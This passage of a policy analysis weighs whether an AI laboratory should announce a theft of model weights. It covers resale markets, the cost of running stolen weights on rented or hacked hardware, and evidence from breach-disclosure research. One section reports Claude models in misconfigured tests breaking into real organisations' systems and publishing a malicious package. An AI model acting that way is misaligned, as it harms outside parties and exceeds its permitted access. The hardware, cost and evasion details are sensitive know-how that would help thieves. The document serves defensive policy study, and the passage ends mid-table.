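A state also has reasons not to share its copy with terrorists. Pita and Gunaratna found no evidence that any state had ever given a terrorist group a biological weapon, and they note that doing so would risk massive retaliation if discovered. A state might be more willing to share a hacking model, since it could lend the model to a friendly criminal group and deny involvement. But that group would learn about the model from the state rather than from the announcement. If the thief is a state, a public announcement would do very little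 to help other attackers get this copy.

A thief who wants to sell a stolen model can already look for buyers on underground forums. Sophos describes Leak Bazaar, a platform for trading stolen corporate data that a well-regarded forum member announced in March 2026. Sophos did not verify the platform's claimed features, but a thief could evidently reach serious criminals through forums like these even if the laboratory never announced the theft.

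An announcement would matter more for buyers outside these circles. Some might hear of the model for the first time, and a terrorist group with money but few contacts in cybercrime might start asking around. The announcement could also make the seller more believable. Anyone can claim to have the weights of a secret model, and most people will assume the claim is a lie until the laboratory admits to a theft.

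The seller also faces the risk that the first buyer will copy the file and resell it. A thief who expects this may prefer to keep the weights and rent out the use of the model. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) explain in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that cybercriminals have long tended to move from selling tools that customers struggled to operate to selling the service itself. Attackers who rented the model would need neither hardware nor the skill to set it up, but the police would have a single operation to find and close.

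Model weights have been posted online without the developer's permission before, though the model was much less dangerous. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a file that anyone could download and share. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the copies kept circulating. Within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

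Knowing where to find Meta's leaked model gave people an advantage for a few hours or days, until the leak became widely known. Meta could not have kept it quiet by refusing to discuss it. A laboratory that found its weights on an obscure site would face a harder decision, because for a short time its announcement might well direct attackers to the copy. It could try to get the file removed first, but it would not know who had already downloaded it.

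The LLaMA leak did not produce an obvious catastrophe, but that is no reassurance about Mythos-class models, because LLaMA could do very little to help a competent criminal. The leak does show how quickly attackers can learn that a model is available and get a copy once somebody publishes it, since they don't have to find or pay a seller.

### Hardware and skill

People could run LLaMA at home mainly because it was small. The memory a model's weights take up is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the size of each. LLaMA's smallest version had about 7 billion weights. Enthusiasts stored each one in 4 bits (half a byte), which shrank the file to about 3.5 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. The largest version had 65 billion weights and took up about 130 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each.

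The leading laboratories do not publish the sizes of their closed models. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, so a trillion is a reasonable figure for a rough calculation. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights would take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold the weights with a little left over for running the model. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would need about half as much memory, though this compression can make the model less capable.

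This takes far more hardware than a laptop, but a successful extortion gang could easily afford it. If a chip cost $3 an hour to rent, a figure assumed for illustration, eight chips would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,000 for a month of continuous use. A larger model would cost more. In its leaked draft, Anthropic described Mythos as expensive to run. A gang attacking thousands of targets at once would also need many servers, while a terrorist group with a single project might need only one.

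Renting chips would also be risky for the gang, because it would have to put stolen weights on a cloud company's machines, and the company might ask who its customer was. Small providers that ask few questions would be more attractive, as would chips that the gang already owned or could use through a hacked account. An announcement might prompt cloud companies to watch for the model, but this would help only if they could recognise it.

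Setting the model up also takes skill. Developers of open-weight models usually supply instructions and compatible software, but a thief may have only the weights. If the model has an unusual design, getting it to work in standard software might take considerable effort. These difficulties would stop many would-be users today, but perhaps fewer each year, because they can ask an ordinary public model for help with the engineering.

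Evidence conflicts on how much unskilled criminals gain from AI once they have it. Hughes and colleagues studied a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from the cybercrime underground, spanning over 15 years. They found that AI had done little to lower the barrier to entry. Skilled criminals used it for routine programming, while beginners got more out of scripts others had already written. By contrast, Anthropic's September report describes a politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking individuals and a state spy who each ran campaigns against multiple victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

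Some of the difference arises because Hughes and colleagues studied ordinary criminals in general, while Anthropic looked for striking cases. But the dates probably matter too. Hughes and colleagues published their study before the Mythos announcement, and wrote that publicly available models had not yet shown an ability to escape from test environments. Models have since escaped from them. The study's results are a good guide to what most criminals were doing with the AI of 2025, but a poor guide to what a gang could do with stolen weights a year or two later.

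The hardware and skill needed to run a model rule out casual and poorly funded attackers, but not some of the people a laboratory should worry about most. Those people are also the most likely to know about the model already and to have contacts who could lead them to a seller. Only some of the attackers who would learn about the model from an announcement could use that information. These might include a well-funded terrorist group with no links to cybercrime, or a capable gang that had never heard of the secret model.

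### Demand, price and fake offers

Publicity could make more people want the stolen copy. If only one thief has it, more buyers should raise the price beyond what poorer groups could pay. The higher price would also give the thief more reason to sell. An insider who had copied the weights out of curiosity might learn from the news that they were worth a lot of money.

Publicity also attracts scammers. BforeAI's *Anthropic Mythos Phishing Domains* (2026) identifies 3,188 web domains that used the Claude or Mythos names between 1 April and 15 May 2026. Some posed as security scanners powered by Mythos, and others offered free or early access. BforeAI sells protection against such domains, and its total overstates the reaction to Mythos. Only about 600 of the domains contained the word "mythos". Many were merely suspicious, and the company acknowledges that some of the security-themed ones could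 belong to genuine businesses.

Researchers who examined malware have found firmer evidence of fake offers, though not of fake Mythos weights. Sophos investigated a site that offered a download called "Claude-Pro Relay", which installed a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to control the victim's computer. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to the security company Trend Micro, criminals who had been spreading malware through fake AI tools since February were also offering fake copies of the code within 24 hours.

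The real code spread too. Windows Report's *Anthropic Claude Code Leak Triggers Malware Campaign on GitHub* describes users copying and redistributing around 513,000 lines of it, while Zscaler, another security company, found malicious versions on GitHub. The fakes could catch careless people but did little to stop others from getting the real code. Once a real copy is free and public, enough people will examine it for a reliable version to become known.

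Fake offers should do more to obstruct a secret sale, because buyers cannot share information about sellers as easily. Suppose a working copy is worth $1 million to a gang, and one of two sellers has the model while the other is a swindler. If the gang cannot tell them apart, each offer has a 50% chance of being real and is worth at most $500,000. If an announcement attracts 48 more swindlers, the chance falls to 2% and the gang should pay at most $20,000. The real thief may not take the risk for that price, and if he leaves the market, only swindlers remain. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for defective used cars as his example.

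Buyers of AI services already have trouble telling what they are getting. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They sent questions to 24 of the models on offer and compared the answers with the patterns the real models produce. Eleven (45.83%) did not match. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The customers included academic researchers, many of whom had published results based on these services.

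These were ordinary commercial models, which a careful buyer could compare with the official version, whereas nobody outside the laboratory could check a stolen, unreleased model that way. But a buyer who wanted a model for its exceptional hacking ability could ask the seller to demonstrate it on a problem that no public model can solve. A swindler would find this hard to fake. Skilled buyers could therefore filter out most false offers, and swindlers would mainly catch people who did not know what to ask for.

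Fake offers also hurt people who have no criminal plans. A developer who downloads supposed Mythos weights out of curiosity may install a program that steals passwords, and a small company may give details of its network to a fake Mythos scanner. This harm is part of the risk that an announcement adds, even though the criminals behind it never had the stolen model.

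## Does an announcement mark the laboratory as easy to break into?

An attacker who cannot get the stolen copy might try to steal another from the same laboratory. The first thief has shown that this is possible, and a public announcement would let other attackers know. This signaling hazard exists only if attackers choose targets partly by their chance of success and the news raises their estimate of that chance.

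Some attackers do seem to choose targets that look easy to break into. Howell, Burruss and colleagues (2019), in *Website Defacement and Routine Activities*, studied hackers who break into websites and replace the contents. Strong protection and some signs that a target was unsuitable deterred recreational hackers, but neither affected those with political motives. The researchers measured protection by a strong military presence, which is only remotely related to a website's security. Still, the difference makes sense. A thief who would take any leading model can pick the laboratory that looks weakest, but one who wants a particular model has to attack the laboratory that holds it.

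### The signal in numbers

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Imagine 1,000 laboratories that look the same from outside. Attackers believe that 30% of them, or 300, have weak security. In a given year, a weak laboratory has a 40% chance of suffering a theft and a strong one has a 5% chance, so thieves rob 120 weak laboratories and 35 strong ones. If a laboratory announces a theft, an attacker who knows nothing else about it can place it among those 155, of which 120 are weak. The chance that it is weak has risen from 30% to about 77%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

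P(weak | theft) = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.77

Suppose every robbed laboratory then repairs its security, and each repair has a 70% chance of making a weak laboratory strong. Of the 120 weak laboratories, 84 become strong and 36 stay weak. The chance that the robbed laboratory is weak is now 36 in 155, or about 23%, which is lower than before the theft.

| What the attacker knows | Chance that the laboratory is weak | Chance of a successful theft within a year |
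|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a theft | 30% | 15.5% |
| There was a theft, and no repair yet | 77% | 32% |
| There was a theft, then a repair | 23% | 13% |

The last column is based on the assumption that attackers treat the theft rates as their own chance of success. Whether the change affects what they do depends on what they stand to gain. If an attempt costs a gang $1 million and the model is worth $4 million to it, the gang needs a chance of more than 25%, so it would attack only between the announcement and the repair. At the same cost, a state that values the model at $100 million needs a chance of just over 1%, so it would attack in all three cases.

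The signal is therefore dangerous mainly before the repair, or when attackers doubt that the repair worked. In this example, their estimate would fall back to 30% only if they saw at least a 61% chance that the repair had worked. They may be less confident than that, because a laboratory has an obvious interest in saying that it has fixed the problem.

An announcement also shows that the laboratory noticed the theft, which is mild evidence of good security. If strong laboratories detect 90% of thefts and weak ones only 50%, about 32 strong and 60 weak laboratories would have a theft to announce. The attacker's estimate of the chance that the laboratory is weak would then rise to 66% instead of 77%.

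Attackers who already think the laboratory is weak learn much less from the news. If their first estimate was 80%, the announcement raises it by only 17 points, to 97%. They may well have formed that opinion from other news. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a secondary account of a case in October, describes how outside researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems. They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages and details of pay, but no source code or model weights. Anthropic had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and closed the access the same day. An attacker could take this as a sign of weakness or of good monitoring. A theft of weights would be a clearer sign of weakness, because a laboratory presumably guards its weights more closely than this kind of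 data.

The announcement changes what attackers believe but doesn't change the laboratory's defences. If the weakness is still there, the original thief can use it again even without an announcement, and so can anyone the thief tells or who finds it independently. The announcement adds risk only by drawing attackers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere or done nothing.

### Why victims get attacked again

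Organisations often suffer a second attack after a first. Publicity is one possible reason, but there are others that don't require anyone to have read about the first attack. Moneva, Leukfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Repeat victimization by website defacement*, borrow two from research on burglary. In the "boost" explanation, an offender who has succeeded once comes back to a target he now knows. In the "flag" explanation, the target has some lasting feature that makes it look vulnerable to any offender. Some repeats also happen by chance.

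Attacks can increase after an announcement for reasons other than the publicity. Microsoft (2024) detected a Russian state group, Midnight Blizzard, in its corporate email on 12 January 2024 and disclosed the attack a week later. In February, the group increased some of its attacks, such as attempts to guess passwords, to as much as ten times their January volume. It already knew that Microsoft was vulnerable and was trying out secrets it had found in the stolen emails. Perhaps it also saw less reason to be discreet once Microsoft had exposed it. Simply comparing the number of attacks before and after the disclosure could therefore wrongly suggest that the publicity had attracted new attackers. A thief who takes model weights may likewise leave with passwords or plans of the network, and could use them even if the laboratory says nothing.

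Moneva and colleagues had far more data, about 9.1 million defacements from January 2010 to April 2017. The hackers had reported these themselves to Zone-H, a public archive where they can show off their work. Repeat attacks on the same site made up 5.6% of the total, and the same hacker had returned in only 6.2% of those repeats. Most repeats therefore came from hackers who were new to the site, unless they had changed their nicknames. They may have seen the site in the archive, or they may have found the same fault independently. The second explanation seems more likely for many, because about three-quarters of defacements belonged to mass attacks on several websites within a short time. Hackers who attack in bulk are probably searching for a common fault, not reading about individual victims.

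Zone-H's operators, who know these hackers well, evidently worry about publicity. They generally refuse to register another attack on the same site for a year, because publicly displaying a vulnerable site could lead hackers to attack it repeatedly. The precaution is reasonable, but it removes most of the first year's repeat attacks from the data. Moneva and colleagues would expect the largest number of repeats in that year. The archive also contains no unpublicised attacks to compare with the publicised ones.

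### Public lists of hacked websites

A study of phishing comes closer to such a comparison. *Evil Searching*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, summarises the study, which examined websites that criminals had hacked to host fake pages. Around 10% of the hacked machines were broken into again within four weeks, and about 20% within six months. In 83% of the later break-ins, the new fake page was in a different directory, which suggests a different criminal.

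Some of these criminals made the inference that the signaling argument describes. They used search engines to find websites that already hosted phishing pages, reasoning that if somebody else could break in, so could they. Others searched for software with known faults. Nearly half of the sites where the researchers found evidence of such searches suffered another break-in within six months, though those sites may have been less secure to begin with.

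Hacked sites whose addresses were published on PhishTank, a public list of phishing pages, were slightly less likely to be broken into again than sites known only within closed communities. The researchers attribute this to publication getting sites repaired, which they say outweighed the help it gave to criminals looking for them. This is a rare test of public notice against restricted notice.

The result is hard to apply to a stolen model. A website's owner may learn of the break-in from the public list, while a laboratory that announces a theft already knows about it, though the announcement might put more pressure on the laboratory to make repairs. A headline about a dangerous AI model also attracts much more attention than an address in a long list. Still, the study shows that more publicity does not always bring more repeat attacks, even when some attackers are looking for earlier victims.

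### Companies after a data breach

Evidence about companies is harder to interpret. *Do Organizations Learn from a Data Breach?* (Buckman, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2017) analysed 2,488 publicly recorded American breaches between 2010 and 2016, of which 267 were repeats at the same organisation. In states where organisations had to notify the attorney general, the rate of further breaches was about 48% higher. The paper attributes this to fuller reporting, since a law that makes companies report breaches also puts more repeat breaches into the records, though the higher rate could also be read as attackers responding to publicity. The findings were preliminary, and the breaches included lost laptops and misplaced paper files as well as attacks.

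In the same study, organisations that had been hacked went longer before their next breach than those whose first breach had no stated cause. The researchers suggest that technical faults may be easier to correct than staff habits. If so, the finding is more encouraging for a laboratory whose thief exploited a network fault than for one whose thief was an employee.

*Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019) followed 4,622 firms after a first breach and compared each firm with itself as state laws changed. Later breaches fell by about half where customers gained the right to take legal action over a breach. Requiring notice to the attorney general had no clear effect. The estimate was an increase of 0.044 breaches a year, with an uncertainty range from a decrease of about 0.08 to an increase of about 0.17. Since the baseline was only 0.108, that range includes substantial effects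 in either direction.

The two studies also have conflicting results on large breaches, which presumably get more press coverage. In the earlier study, breaches that exposed more records tended to be followed sooner by another, but in the later one, firms with larger first breaches had fewer later breaches. The size of a breach is a poor measure of publicity because it is also related to the company's size and how much the company then spends on security.

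Surveys by security companies report high rates of repeat attacks but do not show whether an announcement makes a victim look easy to break into. Edgar's *Repeat Ransomware Attacks Common, Even if You Paid Up* reports a 2024 survey by Cybereason in which 78% of the organisations that paid a ransom were attacked again, 36% of them by the same attacker. Paying shows that a victim is willing to pay, which is different from showing that its security is weak, and criminals can share that information without any press coverage. Cybereason also has a commercial interest in the subject.

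No published study appears to isolate the effect of publicity on later attacks, either on the same company or on its peers. Nwankpa and Schooley (2025), in *Understanding the antecedents of repeat data breach incidents for firms*, note that researchers have paid limited attention to what makes a second attack more likely. UCCS's *How data breaches inform company methods and policies* describes newer work on 1,014 breaches at American companies between 2021 and 2024, but that work covers which types of company suffer repeat breaches and how they change their policies. To measure the effect of publicity, researchers would need to compare announced breaches with similar ones that stayed secret. Public databases don't include secret breaches, but insurers and some regulators may hold suitable records.

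### The unauthorised use of Mythos

The best-known recent case at an AI company is also difficult to interpret. Members of a forum got into Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, reportedly through an outside contractor's environment. They had been using the model regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, and they showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* reports that the group had been using the model to build simple websites. There is no indication that anyone copied the weights. Anthropic was investigating, and said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

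The group was already looking for unreleased models, so the timing is weaker evidence than it first appears that an announcement can attract intruders. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the forum as dedicated to gathering intelligence on unreleased AI models. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, a source also told Bloomberg that the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the group became interested in those without a public launch. The existence of Mythos had also already leaked in March.

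On 7 April, Anthropic also announced that it was sharing the model with dozens of outside organisations, which gave many more people a legitimate way to reach it. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people probably had access and said that a leak "was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The group may have got in that day because the announcement prompted it to try, because access had just become easier, or both. It would help to know when the group first tried, but that does not seem to be public.

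Anthropic had announced a model on 7 April, not a break-in, so the group's success does not test whether attackers respond to signs of weakness. The news of 21 April would be a better test, because from then on anyone could read that a group of enthusiasts had got past Anthropic's restrictions. Lindner immediately inferred that others must have done so too, and said that China had already breached the model. He gave no direct evidence, but his inference shows how readily a security professional can take one break-in as a sign of others. Attackers could reason the same way, but it is not publicly known whether any of them tried to follow the group after the story appeared.

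### Other laboratories with the same weakness

News of a theft may also change what attackers think of other laboratories. In the numerical example, suppose attackers see a 50% chance that a rival laboratory has the same level of security as the victim had, and otherwise keep their original estimate of 30%. The announcement then raises their estimate for the rival to about 54%. Once repairs lower the victim's figure to 23%, the rival is the more attractive target, even though it has announced nothing and may not know it has a problem.

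This is a reason to tell the rival. If the laboratories share a supplier or a careless practice, one laboratory's theft may be the only warning the others get. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked outside systems during testing. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests two days later. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. In one, a model had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded.

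Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. No thief was involved, but a weakness at a shared supplier could expose several laboratories to theft in the same way. OpenAI's public statement led Anthropic to discover a problem it had overlooked for months.

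However, OpenAI could have told Anthropic privately instead. There are few leading laboratories, so a victim could contact the security staff at all of them in an afternoon without alerting criminals. Companies already give such private warnings. Microsoft contacted customers whose secrets it found in the stolen emails, and Anthropic notified everyone affected by its four incidents.

A private warning works less well when the victim does not know who shares its weakness. OpenAI had no obvious way of knowing about Anthropic's incidents, since Anthropic did not know about them either. OpenAI could have warned every leading laboratory, but it would probably have missed smaller developers, universities and cloud companies that might have the same fault. If the thief got in through a supplier, a cooperative supplier could warn all its customers. A private warning is also easier to ignore, because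 no journalist or customer will ask the recipient what it has done.

The leading laboratories, though, seem able to get most of the benefit from a private warning, so their need to know does not justify telling the public. A private warning would also give them time to search before attackers heard the news, and they may need a lot of time. Anthropic's first review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests and still missed the fourth incident. A later search for anything else that had been missed covered about 481 million.

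## How attackers have responded to public warnings

Software flaws provide better evidence about the effect of publicity than breaches at companies do. Public databases give the date each flaw became known, and security companies can count the attacks that use it before and after that date. The public notice usually names the program and describes the flaw, and often comes with a patch, an update that repairs the flaw.

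### A 100,000-fold rise in attacks

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the public knows about it. They took files known to attack published flaws and searched for them in older download records from 11 million computers with Symantec security software. If a file had appeared on a computer before the flaw became public, attackers must have already known about the flaw.

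A study of 11 million computers found 18 flaws, all disclosed between 2008 and 2011, that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Nobody had previously linked 11 of them to these "zero-day" attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they reached fewer than 1,000 computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

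Several features of the study inflate the top of that range. The researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Their search could find only files identical to ones that Symantec later detected, so it missed attackers who altered the file for each victim. Eight of the flaws had also reached three computers or fewer before disclosure, so any widespread use afterwards produces a very large ratio. Still, these problems are unlikely to account for the whole increase, because the number of different malicious files also rose steeply. The researchers attribute that rise mainly to attackers building proven methods into other malware.

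More attacks do not necessarily mean more harm, because harm also depends on how likely each attack is to succeed and how much damage it does if it succeeds. The study counts malicious files that arrived on computers, whether or not the files infected them. Its later figures count only attacks that Symantec's software recognised, and the software presumably blocked many of these.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 hidden attacks each have a 60% chance of success, so 60 succeed. After disclosure, attacks rise a hundredfold to 10,000, but patches and antivirus updates cut the chance of success to 0.5%, so only 50 succeed. But if attacks rose 100,000-fold, to 10 million, the chance of success would have to fall to 0.0006% to keep the number of successful attacks at 60. Flaws for which attacks rose by close to that much probably did more damage after disclosure than before, unless the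 hidden attacks had hit unusually valuable targets.

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, note that even supporters of full disclosure expect it to lead to more attacks, and count on those attacks to push companies into issuing patches. The dispute is over whether faster patching is worth the additional attacks. They say that researchers would have to measure how quickly people patch their computers after a disclosure to settle this.

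### What a published flaw gives an attacker

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, offer a simple model that helps to explain such large increases. In slightly simplified form, the expected number of attacks on a flaw is

*N* × *m* × *k* × *F*

where *N* is the number of potential attackers, *m* is the share who know about the flaw, *k* is the number of attacks each can launch, and *F* is the share of those who know for whom an attack is worth the cost. Publication raises *m*. It can also raise *F*, because attackers no longer have to work out the method for themselves. As users protect their computers, *F* falls again.

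Suppose there are 10,000 potential attackers, each able to launch one attack. At first 1% of them know about a flaw, and an attack is worthwhile for 2% of those who know, so there are two attacks. If publication raises awareness to 50%, and free attack code makes an attack worthwhile for 40% of those who know, there are 2,000 attacks. If awareness rises to 50% but an attack is still worthwhile for 2% of those who know, there are 100.

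News of a stolen model resembles the last case, because it raises awareness without making the model much easier to get. Even 100 is probably too high for it. Attackers who already know about a dangerous model are likely to be the most capable, so *F* should be lower among those who learn about it from the news.

Disclosing any one of the 18 flaws gave attackers a method and a huge number of targets. The date attack code became public is known for only four of the flaws, but in each case it was within a day of the disclosure. Attackers can also study a patch to find out what it repairs, then attack anyone who has not installed it. A laboratory that announces a theft without explaining how the thief got in gives attackers nothing comparable.

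### Attacks on decoy computers

Arora and colleagues tested their model on data from 14 honeypots, decoy computers that have no legitimate users. They randomly selected 328 flaws from a public database and counted attempts to exploit them during nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the flaws.

The paper's simplest comparison suggests that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per decoy per day, compared with flaws that remained secret. This figure appears to contain an arithmetic mistake. Average daily attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the calculation treats the fall as an increase. Recalculating from the paper's own averages gives about 0.27. This corrected figure depends on a high and very uncertain count for secret flaws in the first period, and without that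 period the effect is slightly negative.

The researchers put more trust in a regression that compares each flaw with itself over time. By that estimate, publication added about 0.11 attacks per decoy per day, though the paper gives no margin of error. Releasing a patch for a published flaw was associated with another 0.17. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch but only 16 days after one was published with a patch, which supports the idea that attackers learn from patches.

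This effect is much smaller than the one Bilge and Dumitras found, partly because they selected flaws that attackers were already using, whereas most of the flaws in the decoy study attracted no attacks. The decoy study is also biased, because decoys record automated attacks on anything connected to the internet but miss attackers who pick a particular organisation, as anyone pursuing a stolen model or breaking into a laboratory would have to do.

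### Telling everyone or telling some people first

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared two policies for disclosing software flaws. Under full disclosure, the discoverer tells everyone at once. Under limited disclosure, the discoverer tells the software's maker or security companies before the public. These policies are similar to a laboratory's options of announcing a model's theft publicly or reporting it confidentially.

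One study used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. According to a course summary by Bhattacharya, the alerts date from 2006 and 2007, and all the firms were clients of one security provider. Under full disclosure, attacks began sooner and spread to more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same.

In an article for LSE Business Review, the researchers suggest that attackers moved on earlier because full disclosure had also led defenders to protect themselves earlier. They therefore do not conclude that limited disclosure is better, and their result does not show which policy does more harm. An attack in the first week, before most firms have a defence, is more likely to succeed than one a month later, but a long series of attacks gives attackers more time to find the firms that never defend themselves.

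Full disclosure had a stronger effect in periods when many other flaws became public, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff. The researchers also warn that poorer and less sophisticated groups may suffer more of the harm from disclosure decisions. They could not test this with their data, because every firm in the study paid someone to monitor its network.

The study also compares early publication with late publication. Under limited disclosure the public still finds out eventually, usually when a remedy is available, so the study offers little evidence about keeping a secret indefinitely. Attack counts also leave out an important benefit of disclosure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* finds that disclosure makes software companies release patches faster. Publicity might similarly push a laboratory to repair its security,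 but the laboratory still couldn't patch the stolen copy.

### Exploited flaws in 2025 and 2026

More recent figures come from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 884 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96% of these flaws on or before the day they were published, up from 23.6% in 2024.

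In such cases attackers often did not need a public warning, and silence would mainly have kept the victims from finding out. But 28.96% is probably too high an estimate of how often attackers were first. The company treats a flaw as published when it gets an entry in the standard public catalogue. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some flaws had already appeared in public advisories by then, so attackers may have read about those before exploiting them.

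The rise also did not continue into the first half of 2026, when the share fell to 23.43% of 495 exploited flaws (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). At the same time, the median delay between publication and known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Defenders therefore have less time than they did, but attackers are still far from rushing to exploit each flaw as soon as it is announced.

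Most announcements seem to attract no attackers. VulnCheck (2026) found that by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws published that year, although sample attack code was often public. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly published flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited ones grew by 10%. Some of the new flaws will attract attacks later, and some attacks go undetected, but attackers evidently have many more published flaws to choose from than they can use.

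Publicity also made little difference in the one case where its effect can be checked. When Anthropic announced its programme for finding flaws with Mythos, it warned that such discoveries could help attackers, and the news coverage was intense. Garrity traced 126 published flaws to Anthropic's findings and could confirm attacks on only one, or 0.8%. Overall, the number of newly exploited flaws was 1.4% of the number newly published. The numbers are small, and owners of important software may have patched well-publicized flaws unusually fast. Still, this is some evidence against the idea that attackers simply go after whatever is in the news.

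### The PHP leak of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by perhaps 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. According to a BBC reporter cited in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026), researchers had suspected a weakness in 2024 but could not work out how to attack it until AI models helped them.

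*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that word of the flaws got out a day before the developers had planned to publish them together with the fixes. For a short time, attackers could learn about the flaws while website owners had no fix to install.

Some attackers may have learned of the flaws without the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first known attempts to exploit them to 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. These attackers could have found the flaws independently or heard about them from somebody involved in the repair. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, several security companies had seen attempts by the time the fixes came out, and sample attack code was appearing. What SecurityWeek calls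 "mass activity" began soon afterwards.

Defenders also reacted quickly. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the flaws triggered mass patching worldwide. But *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes website operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had been installed.

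*PHP releases emergency fixes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that some of the world's biggest websites said hackers had targeted them. The hackers may not have broken in, since mass activity of this kind can consist largely of scans and failed attacks.

It is hard to tell how much harm the leak did. It gave attackers a target, and they soon had a method too, but the first known attempts came before the leak, and successful intruders may stay hidden. The leak's effect also cannot be separated from that of the fixes, which came out almost at once and gave attackers something to study.

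### The Tylenol poisonings

The best-known case outside computing of a public warning followed by imitation is from 1982, when seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Extra-Strength Tylenol, a painkiller, that somebody had laced with potassium cyanide. Police drove through the streets for days, telling residents over loudspeakers to throw the product away, and the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled it nationwide.

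Over the following month, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted about 270 incidents of product tampering elsewhere, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence*. The article says that pills tainted with substances such as rat poison and hydrochloric acid made people ill around the country. Time magazine mentions Excedrin, another painkiller, laced with mercuric chloride in Colorado, and pins in Halloween sweets on Long Island.

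Both magazines treat the incidents as the work of copycats, but a count of suspected cases can rise for at least three reasons:

- Some people copied the crime. The poisoned Excedrin and the illnesses suggest that this did happen.
- Others raised false alarms. After a week of warnings, someone with a headache or a misshapen pill might well have suspected poison.
- People also looked harder, so they may have found and reported tampering that would have gone unnoticed a month earlier.

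Neither magazine reports how many incidents fell into each group. Even if only one in ten was real tampering, that would be 27 cases in a month. Estimating how many of those were imitations would also require knowing how many real cases occurred in an ordinary month, when few people were looking for tampering.

News of the murders would have inspired some of the genuine copycats even without the warnings, because seven sudden deaths from a popular medicine would have been national news if the police had never used a loudspeaker. The risk added by the warnings is only the extra imitation they caused.

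However, the warnings also prevented poisonings, which nobody can count directly. Suppose five poisoned bottles were still in homes and shops, each had an 80% chance of killing one person, and 90% of the people who would have taken the capsules obeyed the warning. The warnings would then have saved 3.6 lives on average (5 × 0.8 × 0.9). On these invented figures, they did more harm than good only if they inspired additional copycats who killed more than 3.6 people. *Smithsonian Magazine* calls the surge of tampering "deadly" but gives no number of deaths.

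Silence would have been hard to justify, because the police did not know who the poisoner was or which bottles were dangerous, and so could not warn only the people at risk. The scare also led the FDA to require tamper-resistant seals on over-the-counter medicines, which made it harder for later poisoners to copy the crime unnoticed.

### Which cases are closest to a stolen model

None of these cases is a close match. The table lists them from most to least similar, based mainly on what attackers received and what they still had to obtain.

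| Case | What the public received | What an attacker still needed | What removed the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
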